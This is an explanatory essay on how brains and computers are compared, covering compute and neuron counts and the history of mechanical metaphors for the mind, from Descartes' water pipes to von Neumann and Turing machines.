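# Computer and Machine Metaphors in Comparisons of Human and Artificial Intelligence

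## Neurons, operations and bits: the terms of the comparison

People who compare human and artificial intelligence often describe the brain as a computer, with hardware, memory and a processing speed, and computers as brains, with neurons and the ability to learn. This computer metaphor continues an older habit, as earlier authors likened the mind to water-driven statues and telephone exchanges. Engineers and forecasters also use it to compare brains and machines numerically. They rate both in operations per second or in bytes, and sometimes calculate a year in which machines will match the brain.

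Announcements of new hardware often include such ratings. In December 2023 engineers at Western Sydney University presented DeepSouth, a supercomputer then under construction, with a speed of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, which they described as rivalling the estimated rate in the human brain. A synaptic operation is the handling of one signal at one simulated junction between nerve cells. Their announcement, *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built*, also says the brain performs the equivalent of a billion billion mathematical operations per second, about 4,400 times as many. Both figures can be correct only if one synaptic operation is equivalent to about 4,400 mathematical operations, and the university did not propose such a conversion.

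Other comparisons count different components. Intel compared its 2024 Hala Point system to an owl's brain because the system has room for 1.15 billion artificial neurons. It also has 128 billion artificial synapses, or about 111 per neuron, whereas a human neuron has thousands, so counting synapses would probably have led Intel to choose an animal with a smaller brain. *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), which likens Zhejiang University's machine to a macaque's brain, gives chip figures that work out to roughly 40 synapses per neuron. The computer scientist Lemire (2017) counted transistors, the switches inside a chip, when he placed the most powerful computers close to a bee.

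Sometimes the figure being compared has little to do with what a brain does. In July 2026, TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi* announced, in Turkish, a chip that works at brain speed. The Peking University team had timed how long the chip took to model the folded surface of a human brain, a calculation that no brain performs. The chip took under 10 milliseconds, and *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reported its advantage over a standard AI processor.

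The animal that a machine "equals" therefore depends on what its makers chose to count. Judging that choice requires some knowledge of what can be counted in brains and in machines.

### Powers of ten

Nearly every quantity in this field is written as a power of ten. The raised number is the number of zeros, so 10³ is a thousand, 10⁹ a billion, 10¹² a trillion and 10¹⁵ a thousand trillion. Numbers in between need a multiplier, so DeepSouth's 228 trillion is 2.28 × 10¹⁴. Programmers often write 10¹⁴ as 1e14. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding the raised numbers (10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵), and dividing means subtracting them.

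An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Estimators write their results as powers of ten partly for convenience and partly because they seldom know the inputs to better than a factor of a few, so only the exponent deserves much trust. This notation also makes large gaps look small. An estimate of 10¹⁵ that is wrong by two orders of magnitude is off by a factor of a hundred, which in computing can be the difference between a $10,000 purchase and a $1 million one.

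### How a neuron works

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the textbook account in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Branches called dendrites collect incoming signals and pass them to the cell body. A long fibre, the axon, carries the outgoing signal and splits at its end into many terminals.

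A neuron's membrane keeps different concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and ions rush in, producing a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the terminals, where it lets calcium in, and the calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, pushing its voltage towards or away from its own threshold. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse.

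Synapses vary in strength, and neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of one spike through a synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the two cells the synapse connects, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

This account leaves out the chemicals that neurons release, which spread widely and influence whole groups of cells, the direct electrical junctions between some neurons, and the possible role of non-neuronal cells called glia in the brain's work. Experts disagree about how much of this an estimate must include. Carlsmith noticed that they tend to begin from different defaults. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be safely dropped. Since there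 is little evidence either way, their estimates depend heavily on where they start.

### How many neurons, how many synapses

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. *All brains are made of this*, a comparison of 27 species, describes how researchers obtain such numbers. They break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent that destroys the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, then suspend the nuclei in a known volume of liquid to count them. A marker protein distinguishes the nuclei of neurons from those of other cells, though not every type of neuron carries it.

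The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. He reconstructed the four counts as roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84, and its data give an average between about 61 and 73 billion. Neither sex nor age nor brain weight clearly explains the gap. Before 2009 the accepted number was 100 billion, for which he could find no source.

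This matters little for comparisons with computers, because the range from 61 to 99 billion neurons spans a factor of 1.6, and both ends round to 10¹¹ at the nearest power of ten.

The number of synapses is less certain than the number of neurons. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, multiplies 86 billion neurons by about 7,000 synapses each and gets 6 × 10¹⁴. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, use about 10¹⁴. Most published figures fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, so any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses has a tenfold uncertainty even before any assumption about what a synapse does.

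An exact neuron count does not explain how a brain works. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

### Transistors, bits and FLOPs

The basic part of a computer is the transistor, a tiny switch in which a voltage controls whether current flows. Designers treat its two states, on and off, as 1 and 0. A single 1 or 0 is a bit, the smallest unit of information, and eight bits make a byte. Transistors can be arranged to combine bits, for instance by producing a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers build arithmetic from these logical operations.

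A processor's clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps its steps in order. At each tick the circuits take in the results of the previous step and begin the next one. A processor with a three-gigahertz clock takes three billion steps a second, whereas brains have no standard clock.

A central processing unit, or CPU, has a modest number of fast cores that can carry out long sequences of varied instructions. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same step to many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but the design also turned out to suit AI. Data centres for modern AI run clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). Neuromorphic machines, such as Hala Point, have circuits that imitate spiking neurons. Their input consists of spikes, whereas a CPU or GPU takes in a stream of bits, according to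 Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain*.

The usual measure of work is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step on two numbers in scientific notation. To multiply 300 by 2,500, for example, a computer holds the numbers as 3.0 × 10² and 2.5 × 10³ (in practice it uses powers of two). It multiplies 3.0 by 2.5 to get 7.5 and adds the exponents to get 5, which gives 7.5 × 10⁵, or 750,000. The whole multiplication counts as one FLOP. Each FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, so counting FLOPs gives a very different total from counting transistor switchings for the same calculation.

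FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, just as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. In 2020 Carlsmith put the V100, a widely used GPU, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion.

A computer's power depends on its memory and on how fast it can move data, as well as on its FLOP/s. If numbers don't reach the arithmetic units in time, those units sit idle. Carlsmith gives the example of the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed more memory for its synaptic weights than he had, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith therefore warns against judging any particular computer by his FLOP/s figures alone.

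### Parameters, training and running

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such devices could carry out simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to that paper. Today's networks are software made up of nodes arranged in layers, with an input layer at one end and an output layer at the other. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the layers in between hidden layers, and modern systems have many of them.

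Each node computes a weighted sum. If its inputs are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, and its weights for them are 2.0, −1.0 and 3.0, the sum is 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.6. The node then applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Computing the sum takes three multiplications and two additions, which make five FLOPs. If each of a thousand nodes receives signals from a thousand others, the layer has a million weights, and one pass through it takes about two million FLOPs, or two per weight.

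The weights make up all or nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters is not a measure of ability, though people often treat it as one. Claessens (2026) notes in *Un paramètre d’IA, qu’est-ce que c’est* that a model can have ten times as many parameters as another without giving better answers.

Training begins with more or less random parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. Running the trained model takes far less computation, because it needs only the pass from input to output, with the parameters fixed. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times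 more. On a V100 at full speed, the classification takes a ten-thousandth of a second and the training 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day.

Training has since come to use much more computation. In December 2026, Our World in Data, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, put the largest estimate at 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One V100 would need about 300,000 years to do them. By the same data, a typical training run for a notable model has needed about 4.3 times as many calculations with each year since 2010, although about half of these models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

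Anyone comparing a brain with a machine has to specify whether they mean the computation used to train a model or to run it. The brain's rate in operations per second should be compared with the rate at which a trained model runs, and does not directly measure the computation needed for training. The brain does not separate training from running, because its synaptic weights keep changing while it works.

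### Three claims to examine

The first, historical claim is that each age has modeled the mind on its leading machine. If so, the computer may owe some of its appeal to being the leading machine of our time. It might still be the right model, since a long series of poor comparisons does not prove that this one is poor.

The second is that the quantities of brains and computers do not convert cleanly into each other. Vegesna and colleagues count each synapse as one weight and so credit humans with about 100 trillion parameters. But a synapse is a living structure whose strength changes over time, and one fixed number may not be a fair summary of it. Published estimates of the whole brain's computing power in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that a useful estimate needs no exact equivalence. He asks how much computing would be enough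 to do what the brain does, which does not assume that the brain performs anything like a FLOP.

The third claim is that nobody should use an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict the date of human parity, the state in which machines do as well as people on a stated set of tasks and by a stated measure. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both built forecasts around the time when affordable hardware would equal the brain. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* used a comparison with bees to make a self-described wild guess of about 2045 for transformative AI. The standard objection is that hardware does nothing without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and had further arguments. Machine learning has also weakened the objection somewhat, because training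 uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write.

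## How minds have been described as machines, from water works to computers

People who claim that every age models the mind on its leading machine usually support this with a list. The philosopher John Searle wrote the best-known one in 1984, and the IT History Society quotes it in full. When Searle was a child, adults assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard. He added that the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington thought it worked like a telegraph, that Freud often compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, that Leibniz compared it to a mill, and that, he had been told, some ancient Greeks thought it worked like a catapult. The psychologist Robert Epstein gave a longer sequence in his 2016 essay *The Empty Brain*, excerpted in History News Network's *The brain is not a computer*. He took it from *In Our Own Image* (2015) by the AI expert George Zarkadakis. It runs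 from clay, into which a god breathed a spirit, through bodily fluids, clockwork, electricity and the telegraph to the computer.

Comparisons that look alike in such lists had different uses. Some led to experiments that refuted them, and two came from philosophers arguing that machinery cannot explain the mind.

### Water in the nerves

The water works on these lists come mainly from René Descartes. His *Treatise on the Human Being* describes an imaginary body, a statue of earth that God had built to work like ours but without a soul. Descartes wrote the book around 1630, withheld it when the Church condemned Galileo, and died before it was published in 1662.

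Descartes compared the nerves to the water pipes in the royal gardens, where water pressure alone moved mechanical statues and even made them play instruments. The muscles and tendons were the engines and springs, the heart was the source of the water, and the cavities of the brain were the control pit where all the pipes met. The animal spirits, a very fine fluid like a wind or a flame that separated from the blood in the brain, ran through the nerves as water ran through the pipes. Objects that touched the senses were like visitors who stepped on a certain flagstone and made a statue of a bathing Diana hide among the reeds. The soul, once God had added it, sat in the brain like the keeper of the fountains, who could start, stop or redirect the water.

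Descartes gave an early and clear account of a reflex, in which the soul plays no part. When a foot comes near a fire, the heat tugs a thread that runs inside the nerve up to the brain. The thread opens a small pore there, and spirits flow down the nerve into the muscles, which pull the foot away.

Physicians in Alexandria wrote of spirits in the nerves around 250 BCE. Galen adopted the idea in the second century CE, and it remained part of medicine for the next fifteen hundred years, though he never settled what the spirits consisted of. Descartes described them as a fluid that moved muscles by flowing through the nerves like water through pipes, which made the idea testable. If fluid from the brain moves a muscle, the muscle should swell when it contracts and stop moving when it is cut off from the brain.

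The Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam checked both within a few years. When he irritated the cut end of a frog's nerve, the muscle contracted with no brain attached. To test for swelling, he sealed frog muscle in a syringe whose narrow end held a drop of water, which a swelling muscle would push outwards. The drop moved inwards with a whole heart and hardly moved with a thigh muscle, so neither had swelled. Swammerdam wrongly trusted the larger effect. Muscles keep their volume when they contract, and the beating heart had probably compressed some trapped air.

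Swammerdam suggested that a nerve carries something like the vibration that runs along a plank. He could not say how this might work, as the zoologist Matthew Cobb points out in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), which follows such comparisons over four centuries. Nobody based an experiment on the idea. Physicians, including Herman Boerhaave, who edited Swammerdam's work, continued to explain nerves by animal spirits well into the eighteenth century.

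### Clockwork

Descartes also compared the body to a clock, a mill and a church organ. He argued that the body's functions follow from the arrangement of its organs, just as a clock's movements follow from its counterweights and wheels, so no further soul is needed to explain them.

The Danish anatomist Nicolas Steno drew a research method from this idea in a lecture he gave in Paris in 1665 and published in 1669. He argued that people can understand a machine only if its maker explains it or if they take it apart and study what the pieces do, separately and together. Since the brain is a machine and its maker has not explained it, he concluded, anatomists have to take it apart. He asked for better tools, such as a new kind of circular saw or a liquid that dissolves bone, because opening the skull by force damaged what he wanted to see.

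Andrault (2016), in *Anatomy, Mechanism and Anthropology. Nicolas Steno's Reading of L'Homme*, describes how Steno used this method against Descartes. Descartes held that soul and body were joined at the pineal gland, a small structure near the middle of the brain that leaned in different directions to steer the spirits. His explanations of sensation, voluntary movement and attention all depended on this leaning. Steno's dissections showed that the gland cannot lean without tearing, and that the vessels around it are veins, not the arteries the theory required.

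Louis de La Forge, who defended Descartes, used the same clock comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that we can work out how a clock tells the time because we can see its wheels, but the working parts of a body are too small to see. He compared an anatomist who describes the visible shape of a brain to someone who describes the case of a watch, which a watchmaker could alter in a thousand ways without changing the time it shows. La Forge therefore thought it was legitimate to guess about hidden parts. Steno objected that many different mechanisms can produce the same movements, and that only inspection can show which one nature uses.

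In an essay for the testing company TÜV SÜD, Cobb credits Steno with the approach that brain researchers have followed for more than 350 years. They have looked inside dead brains, removed parts of living ones and recorded the electrical activity of neurons, but they still do not understand how even tens of neurons work together. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the kinds of experiment that neuroscientists perform on brains on a microprocessor, a machine whose workings engineers know completely. The results gave them no meaningful understanding of the chip. Abrahams (2018), in *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain*, notes that Jonas and Kording took this as a warning about the methods of neuroscience, though they could equally have used it as an argument against the computer metaphor.

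A century after Descartes, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected the idea of a separate soul, which Descartes had compared to the keeper of the fountains. In *Man a Machine* (1748), La Mettrie called the human body a large watch. He wrote that a man differs from an ape as Christiaan Huygens's planetary clock differs from an ordinary watch, by having more wheels and springs. The engineer Jacques de Vaucanson had recently built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck, and La Mettrie thought a talking machine was no longer impossible.

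La Mettrie argued mostly from medicine, noting that fever, opium and hunger all change the mind along with the body. He also cited pieces of heart that go on beating, a beheaded rooster that ran into a wall, turned and kept running, and cut-up polyps whose pieces grow into whole animals. These examples did not fit the comparison to a watch well, so he had to describe a machine that winds its own springs and place the power of movement in living tissue itself. Riskin (2015) finds the same tension throughout modern science, where researchers since the seventeenth century have treated living things both as machines and as something other than machines, usually without noticing the contradiction.

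Leibniz thought that no mechanism could account for perception. He imagined a thinking, perceiving machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. The passage that Searle lists as an example of the machine metaphor was therefore an objection to it.

### Telegraph wires

Physiologists had reasons to think that nerves were electrical before anyone built a practical telegraph. In 1791 Luigi Galvani published experiments in which electricity made the legs of dead frogs jump, and he compared a muscle fibre to a tiny Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Alessandro Volta disagreed with Galvani about where the electricity came from, and during the dispute he invented the battery, which later powered telegraphs. By the 1840s Emil du Bois-Reymond, in Berlin, was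 recording the currents of active nerves and muscles with a sensitive galvanometer.

When the telegraph spread in the 1840s, journalists and engineers described it as the nation's nervous system. Others compared the nervous system to a telegraph. The inventor Alfred Smee wrote in 1850 that the body telegraphs to the brain whatever it sees, hears or feels. *The Metaphoric Circuit* (Otis, 2002) quotes an 1851 lecture in which du Bois-Reymond said that the "animal machine" had contained a model of the telegraph long before engineers made one. He thought the resemblance might extend to causes as well as effects.

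In 1863, Hermann von Helmholtz compared nerves to telegraph wires. The same kind of current, he wrote, can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at the end of the line. He concluded that all nerves carry the same kind of signal and that sight differs from hearing because the brain interprets the signals differently. His teacher Johannes Müller had taught instead that each kind of nerve has its own energy. Helmholtz was broadly right about the signals, since a spike in the optic nerve is the same sort of event as a spike in the auditory nerve. Epstein says Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph, but this passage is about nerves.

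Helmholtz also found an important difference between nerves and telegraph wires. Around 1850 he measured the speed of the signal in a frog's nerve at about 27 metres per second, or roughly 100 kilometres an hour, whereas a telegraph signal crosses a country almost at once. In the late 1860s, Julius Bernstein argued that the nerve signal is a change in the membrane's voltage that renews itself as it travels, while a signal in a wire weakens with distance.

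According to *Using Metaphors to Understand the Brain*, a set of lecture slides, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley borrowed the mathematics of signals in wires for their 1952 model of how a neuron produces a spike. A telegraph wire has no membrane whose resistance changes with its voltage, so they had to add equations for one. With these additions, the old comparison between nerves and wires became a theory precise enough to predict the shape and speed of a spike.

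Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who did most to establish that neurons are separate cells, compared a single neuron to a telegraph, with one apparatus to receive currents, one to transmit them and one to distribute them. But he rejected the comparison for the whole brain. He wrote in 1894 that a fixed grid of wires cannot gain new lines or stations, whereas mental exercise can improve a brain, especially while it is developing.

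### The telephone exchange

A telephone exchange can connect any caller to any other, so the comparison met part of Cajal's objection. The French philosopher Henri Bergson wrote that the brain is "no more than a kind of central telephonic exchange", which allows communication or delays it. Like Leibniz, he used a machine to argue that there are things a brain cannot do. In his view, the brain adds nothing to what it receives and does not manufacture perceptions.

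Others used the telephone exchange to explain how the brain works. In the version that Abrahams describes, the brain holds memories, and the associations between them are like the cords that an operator plugs in to connect two callers. This fits the idea that learning consists of new connections, but it doesn't explain where the messages come from or who decides which calls to connect. Cobb adds that a switchboard lacks even simple feedback loops, in which a signal returns to influence its own source. The image still appears in popular writing. In 2014, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene described consciousness as information circulating in a "dense switchboard" of neurons.

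One comparison with the telephone was precise enough to be proved wrong for high notes. *The telephone theory* recounts how the Scottish physiologist William Rutherford proposed in 1886, ten years after Bell invented the telephone, that the ear works like one. Helmholtz had compared the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear, to a piano, with different places responding to different notes. Rutherford thought that the whole membrane vibrates with the sound and that the nerve sends signals to the brain at the same frequency. However, a single neuron can hardly fire more than about a thousand times a second, and young people hear tones of up to 20,000 cycles per second. Nerve fibres do fire in time with low notes, so Rutherford was right about that part of the range.

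Engineers who planned exchanges and house cabling drew "wiring diagrams", and the term passed into neuroscience. In 1922 the psychologist Leonard Troland wanted one for human vision. Decades later Eric Kandel traced the connections that make the sea slug *Aplysia* withdraw its gill, and drew a circuit diagram that was, in Cobb's words, "a metaphor, a description and a hypothesis". The diagrams have explained less about larger systems. A circuit of some thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach can produce very different behaviours, and very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. The human brain functions quite differently under anaesthesia, although its physical connections stay the same.

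In 1946 the physicist Roland Meyerott thought that even a complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system could not explain how the animal locates an object and acts on it, because that depends on timing as well as connections. In 1974 the psychologist Stuart Sutherland imagined a diagram that also gave the probability of transmission at every synapse. He wrote that somebody could use it to simulate a brain and still not understand how the brain works.

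### The computer and the neuron

The model of the neuron as a logical unit came before the computer. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation by analysing how a person calculates on paper, reading a symbol, applying a rule and writing another symbol. McCulloch and Pitts knew Turing's work, and their 1943 model treated each neuron as either on or off. A neuron fires when enough of its inputs are active at the same moment. A neuron with two inputs expresses "A and B" if it needs both to fire, and "A or B" if it needs only one. An inhibitory input, which prevents firing, supplies "not". Networks of these neurons can express any statement that combines the three, so the nervous system seemed to embody logic.

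In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a plan for an electronic computer that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data. To describe the machine's logic without going into its electronics, he followed McCulloch and Pitts and treated its basic elements as simplified neurons, which vacuum tubes could imitate. He compared the arithmetic, control and memory units to the associative neurons of the human nervous system, and the input and output units to its sensory and motor neurons. He noted that he was leaving out some features of real neurons, including the change in a neuron's threshold after it fires.

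The first influential design for a modern computer contained a theory of the brain. Abrahams observes that McCulloch and Pitts's paper predates the computer metaphor and may have prompted von Neumann to suggest it. Abrahams also notes that engineers took words such as "memory" and "language" from human faculties. In 1949 McCulloch in turn proposed describing the brain in terms "thoroughly familiar to the electrical engineer", treating its anatomy as a wiring diagram and the neuron as a relay in a computing machine.

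Epstein presents von Neumann's short book *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) as the extreme case of comparing the brain to a computer, in which the mathematician "stated flatly" that the nervous system is *prima facie* digital. The Latin phrase means "at first sight", and von Neumann went on to qualify the claim. A spike either occurs or does not, like a digital signal, but spikes also trigger chemical changes that vary continuously, and a process in the nervous system may switch between digital and analog forms several times. He ended by suggesting that the brain's internal language differs in structure from the logic and mathematics that people write down.

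Neuroscience took more from the computer than from any earlier machine. Cobb lists feedback loops, information, codes and computation among the concepts that have dominated thinking about the brain since the 1950s. Psychologists could now write theories of reasoning as programs, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved theorems. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network whose connections change with experience, and ran a version of it on an ordinary computer.

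The original logical theory, which Cobb calls influential but mistaken, did not last. Pitts himself conceded in 1955 that the connections between individual cells are not fixed in advance, and that only the types of cell that connect from one place to another are roughly fixed. Engineers could not build a conventional computer with connections specified so loosely. Abrahams argues that learning is impossible within the computer metaphor, but this is true only of a machine whose program stays fixed, and the program of Rosenblatt's machine changed. Cobb objects instead that a computer waits for input and processes it, whereas a brain is an active organ in a body, whose structure was shaped by evolution. He still thinks that the brain is more like a computer than like a clock.

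*Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026) is an interview with the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, author of *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She and her host discuss analogy as one of three strategies that scientists use to simplify what they study, alongside mathematics and the reduction of wholes to parts. An analogy deliberately ignores some differences, as von Neumann's simplified neurons did, so such mismatches alone do not refute it. Its usefulness depends on whether the omitted features affect the question being asked. Neurons' changing thresholds made no difference to the design of the EDVAC, but they may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how a neuron works.

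### Did the technology lead?

Checking the originals shows that several entries on the familiar lists are wrong. Epstein says that the invention of hydraulic engineering in the third century BCE led to the popularity of the humours, the four bodily fluids that ancient doctors thought governed health and temperament. But Abrahams dates Hippocrates, who taught the doctrine, to 460–370 BCE, so he died about seventy years before that century began. Following Zarkadakis, she says that the doctrine and Greek hydraulics emerged together, with the water clock as the model. Epstein could reply that he meant only the doctrine's later popularity, but then engineering would have spread the idea without producing it. His sequence also begins with clay, which is not a machine.

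In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, Marcus (2015) writes that Descartes thought the brain was a kind of hydraulic pump. In Descartes's *Treatise*, however, the heart does the pumping, and the brain is where the pipes meet. Marcus says Freud compared the brain to a steam engine, while Searle says he compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems. Searle also mentions a comparison of the brain to a catapult by some ancient Greeks, but says he only heard about it from others. He says Sherrington compared the brain to a telegraph system, but Sherrington is now better known for likening the waking brain to an "enchanted loom", an image he published in 1940, when mechanical looms were more than a century old.

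The latest technology does not always supply the image, either. Descartes wrote about weight-driven clocks, which had existed since the thirteenth century. His treatise appeared in French in 1664, the same year as *Cerebri anatome* by the English physician Thomas Willis, who used the image of gunpowder instead. Brown and Key (2023) explain in *Foundations of Human and Animal Sensory Awareness* that Willis thought the tissue of brain and nerves too soft, and the opening of a valve too slow, to produce a quick reflex, so he supposed that particles in the animal spirits explode. Gunpowder was hardly new, and Willis chose it because it matched the speed of a reflex.

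New technologies have not always caught on as metaphors for the brain. In 1969 the neuroscientist Karl Pribram proposed that memory works like a hologram, then a recent invention, but few colleagues took up the idea. Some researchers have compared the brain with the internet or cloud computing, and Graham, in *An Internet in Your Head*, argues that the internet should replace the computer as the guiding metaphor. The internet metaphor has the advantage of representing a distributed system that changes its connections. Cobb calls such comparisons relatively rare and notes that engineers designed the internet to keep working even when it loses key parts, whereas damage to certain areas of the brain can be devastating.

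After these corrections, a weaker pattern remains. Scientists have often described the brain in terms of machines they knew, and since the nineteenth century these have mostly been communication machines. The computer scientist John Daugman traces a similar succession in his essay *Brain metaphor and brain theory* and warns that computation may be the latest in the series, though whether that counts against the computer metaphor is a separate question.

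The reason for this pattern is less clear. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2013), a page about Searle's writings, reports his view that people compare the brain to the latest technology because they do not understand the brain very well. *The brain and the computer* attributes the habit to human vanity. Abrahams suggests, more interestingly, that machines produce results like ours because engineers build them to take over human work. Charles Babbage, for instance, designed his mechanical calculator of the 1830s to spare scientists the drudgery of arithmetic. The resemblance comes from the machine's purpose and does not show how a person does the same job. A program that gives the same answer as a human has used one of many possible methods, and Steno raised the same objection to guesses about the hidden parts of the brain.

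## What it means to call the brain a computer

People who call the brain a computer can mean at least four things. Some mean that it resembles a desktop machine, with a processor, a memory and a program. Others mean that a computer could simulate it, or that it computes functions in the mathematical sense. Still others mean that it is literally a computer, as much as a laptop is. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another, and defenders and critics of the metaphor are frequently arguing about different claims.

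Three examples help to distinguish the claims. A pile of loose transistors has the parts of a computer but is not one. A thermostat responds sensibly to its surroundings with very little machinery. A computer can simulate the weather, but nobody thinks the weather is a computer.

### A processor, a memory and a program

Most laptops and phones still follow the design von Neumann set out in the 1940s, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory, carries them out in order and stores the results. In *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), the neuroscientist Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap of the AI company DeepMind argue that critics of the metaphor usually have this kind of machine in mind, and they agree that the brain works nothing like one. Brains handle enormous numbers of signals at once and spread what they learn over many cells instead of keeping it in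 numbered memory slots. They also control a body whose movements change what the senses pick up next.

A mechanical thermostat partly shares this last feature. It contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating, which then warms the strip. It has no processor, memory or program, and its output keeps changing its input. In this respect a brain is more like a thermostat than like a program that reads a file, prints a result and stops. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek objected in 1999 that the computer metaphor neglects this kind of control. Richards and Lillicrap reply that computers can control things too, as a laptop wired to a heater would, so the objection applies more to one way of using computers than to computers in general.

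The resemblance also varies with the task and the machine. People who do long division or sort a list work step by step, rather like a processor, while GPUs and neuromorphic chips depart from the step-by-step plan. But resemblance also depends on how the parts are arranged. A pile of transistors has the same parts as a laptop but does not resemble it in any way that matters. Similarly, a machine with as many artificial neurons as an owl has neurons does not necessarily resemble an owl's brain.

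### Simulating a brain

Simulating a system on a computer does not make the system a computer. To forecast the weather, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the temperature, pressure and wind in each box change over a series of short time steps, but the atmosphere is not therefore a computer. The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes the same point about neurons in *Brains as Computers* (2022). A computer can solve Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for a neuron's voltage in small steps, but the voltage itself does not change in those steps. Richards and Lillicrap, whose paper Brette was answering, agree with him on this point and add that simulating a bouncing ball does not make the ball a computer.

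Some critics doubt that a computer could simulate a brain at all. Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), presents and opposes two arguments by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. Both start from the fact that no computer can model certain complex systems accurately enough to rely on, because their equations have no exact solutions and small initial errors grow large. Yet people regularly cope with such systems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems, which no computer can do accurately enough, so brains are not computers.

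The thermostat is a counterexample to the step about modelling. It keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting air currents, and a modern one does so with a microprocessor, which is a computer. A computer can therefore regulate a system it cannot model, provided it keeps measuring and correcting.

Their other argument is that the brain itself belongs to the class of systems that no computer can model, which would rule out a faithful copy of one. But a weather simulation keeps producing realistic storms and fronts even after it diverges from the real weather, which happens within a few weeks. A simulated brain might similarly diverge from the person it was copied from and still work like a human brain. It would not reliably predict what that person will do, but it would be enough for someone who only wanted a machine with human abilities. This reply assumes that modellers have equations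 for everything that matters in the brain, as they largely do for the atmosphere. They do not yet have such equations even for the worm with 302 neurons.

### Functions and universal machines

In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives one output for each input. For example, doubling turns 7 into 14. A function is computable if a person could get the right output for every input by mechanically following a finite recipe, or algorithm, such as long division. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians began to suspect that some problems had no algorithm, but they could not prove it without an exact definition of an algorithm. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied one. The two definitions looked very different but covered the same functions, as has every serious definition since. Most computer scientists therefore accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing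 machine can carry out any algorithm.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Suppose the tape holds three strokes and the machine has two rules. If it reads a stroke, it moves one square to the right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. It finishes with four strokes on the tape, and it adds one to any number written this way. A machine that doubles numbers needs a different list of rules.

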